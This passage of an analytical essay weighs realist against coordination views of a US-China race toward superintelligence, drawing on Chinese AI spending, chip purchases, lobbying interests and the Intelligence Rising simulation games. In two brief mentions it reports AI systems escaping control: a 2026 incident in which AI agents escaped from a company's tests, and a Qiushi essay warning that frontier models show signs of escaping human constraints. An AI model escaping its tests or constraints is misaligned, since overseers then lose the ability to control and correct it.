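Rendall and colleagues find little public sign of this. They point out that AI development still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Chinese leaders don't talk or behave, at least in public, as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst who describes the AI race as having no winners and many losers. Forlini quotes Triolo's view that Xi wants a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety," although Triolo thinks any agreement is a long way off.

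China's spending plans point mostly toward using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In January 2025, China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, which would be roughly $800 billion. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the American one is mostly private money and the Chinese fund is only one source of state support. Still, a government in a desperate race would probably try harder to close a gap of that size.

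Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than their government. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual goal. The government could adopt such a goal or let companies pursue it on their own. An American official who judged China only by government plans might therefore miss a Chinese company's progress toward superintelligence.

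China's chip purchases are hard to interpret. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply of chips, though he thought they were many years behind. A country that expected superintelligence within two years would buy every good chip it could get. China may instead be accepting weaker chips now to become independent, because it expects a long rivalry and fears that Washington will cut off its supply. This explanation fits a realist view of China quite well, but it implies a slow rivalry over industrial power.

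In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Some defenders of racing say China has held back only because its leaders don't yet understand the stakes. If the essay reflects what leaders think, that explanation is becoming weaker. Realists should then expect a visible Chinese push toward superintelligence before long, and supporters of coordination should expect China to press harder for limits. One essay isn't enough to tell which will happen, and the people who decide how much computing power to buy may not read the journal.

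George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, whom Forlini quotes, is less reassuring about Xi's motives. He says Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that China will set its own pace without American permission. That ambition doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Factories, robots and drones that use AI could also change the balance, and a government that cared mainly about those might lose little from a limit on the most advanced models.

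On the public evidence, China is competing hard in AI but has not begun a national drive for superintelligence. A secret program is possible, and outsiders would have trouble finding a small one. But the absence of evidence for a Chinese race is no reason to conclude that China is hiding one.

### Who gains from talk of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats.

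The companies have a good deal to gain from fear of China. They can use it to argue against regulation and for faster approval of data centers, government contracts, and measures against Chinese competitors. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." Military planners and members of Congress can use the same fear to defend a budget.

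But these interests don't all align. Anthropic benefits if China can't buy advanced chips, while Nvidia loses sales. Chinese companies and officials who want subsidies can use the American threat just as Americans use the Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues also think that some people who promote the story sincerely believe it. A claim can be profitable and still be true, so evidence about who benefits is only a reason to check it more carefully.

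Ó hÉigeartaigh also suggests, more troublingly, that talk of a race could help create one. In the earlier example with a disaster cost of 10, a state should pause if it is at least 35 percent confident that its rival will pause too. Suppose Chinese leaders start out 40 percent confident. If American speeches about dominance lower that to 30 percent, China should switch from pausing to racing, even though neither country's technology or goals have changed. Americans would then see China racing and conclude that they had been right about the race.

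American rhetoric about winning the AI race could plausibly influence Chinese policy, but there is little direct evidence that it has done so. Chinese officials complain more about export controls than about speeches, and the controls probably did more than any talk of superintelligence to convince Beijing that it needed its own chips. The effects of the controls and the rhetoric are hard to separate, though, because American officials justify the controls partly by the need to win. Softer language from Washington might not reassure Chinese officials while the controls remained.

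If talk can start an arms race, different talk might prevent one, which contradicts the realist claim that international anarchy compels states to race. But a speech alone can't end a race that both sides have already joined.

### What simulation games can show

Neither government has yet faced a decision about an AI that might give it a decisive advantage. Some researchers have tried to explore that decision with games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI".

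Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. An outside expert questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen, and the researchers grouped the answers into 12 recurring patterns. The findings therefore rest on the facilitators' recollections, not on a count of how often each outcome occurred or a comparison between games with different rules.

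Much of what the facilitators remember fits the realist view. Companies generally sided with their own governments. Spying was widespread, and players often stole AI models or the methods behind them. Teams that agreed to slow down and work on safety had trouble trusting each other, and deception was common. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally.

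Other patterns in the games support coordination. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Governments usually had to impose that cooperation by nationalizing companies or forming partnerships with them. The teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so the race didn't leave one side dominant. As the facilitators ran more games, they became more worried about war and came to think that the most important agreement was a promise that each side could keep its own system of government. With such a promise, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race.

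An agreement to verify chip counts would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival to overthrow it later. Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait until its victory was certain before promising not to overthrow China's government, but by then China would have no way to enforce the promise. A mutual promise made while the two sides were still roughly equal would be more believable.

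Games like this can reveal moves that planners had overlooked and show how one decision leads to another. They are much weaker evidence of how often governments would race. The designers of Intelligence Rising built it around race-like conditions, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether a race would begin without those conditions. The players also know that nobody will die if they attack, while a real president would have advisers, allies and voters, and much more reason to be afraid. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties, and playing a Chinese leader convincingly is surely harder.

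Some problems that arose in the games have since occurred in practice. The facilitators found that governments in the games usually reacted slowly, and that American elections disrupted long-term plans. In 2026 the United States and China agreed on an incident channel only after AI agents had escaped from a company's tests and prominent researchers had raised the alarm. This is one example, but it suggests that the governments in the games weren't slow only because the players were amateurs.

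### Which predictions have fared better

Realists were right to expect that an appeal to shared danger would not by itself produce limits. Both governments dismissed the September proposals within days, and people on the Chinese side suspected a trick. Since then, the two have cooperated only on measures that required little sacrifice, such as an incident channel and a promise to involve people in military decisions, neither of which weakens a country's AI.

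The lack of limits so far is only weak evidence for the realist view, because diplomacy is slow and most supporters of coordination didn't expect limits by 2026 either. Suppose a realist had put the chance of no limits by the end of the year at 95 percent, and a supporter of coordination had put it at 85 percent. Someone who began by considering the two views equally likely should now put the chance that the realist is right at about 53 percent.

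China has concentrated on spreading AI through its economy, and it has ordered few of the best American chips that it can legally buy. If the structure of the international system were enough to force a race to superintelligence, China, which is behind, should be trying hard to catch up by now. Realists can reply that China is preparing for a longer contest or has yet to grasp what superintelligence would mean. Both replies are reasonable, but they replace the claim that states must race with the claim that states will race if they hold certain beliefs, which is much closer to what supporters of coordination think.

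American policy also fits the strict realist account poorly. Officials in Washington talk about winning, but they have allowed chip sales to China, restricted them again and disagreed with one another in public. Domestic interests explain these reversals better than anarchy does. They also help explain Trump's hostility to a slowdown, since he wanted to preserve the American lead and was speaking to people who build AI hardware.

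Supporters of coordination can point out that a frightening accident and public warnings came before the two governments agreed to talk, to report incidents and perhaps to compare tests. But the trade negotiations gave both leaders other reasons to announce some progress that autumn, and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails even as he agreed to the channel. The realist view will look stronger if the talks lead only to more talks.

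The most important predictions remain untested because neither government has had to choose between a real advantage and a limit it could verify. Nobody knows whether China would race if its leaders became convinced that superintelligence was near, or whether the United States would slow down if China offered to do the same. Smaller decisions may provide some evidence sooner. If one country used the new channel to report an accident that embarrassed it, or delayed a powerful model because of a test the two had agreed on, it would be giving something up for shared safety. Neither country is known to have done either.
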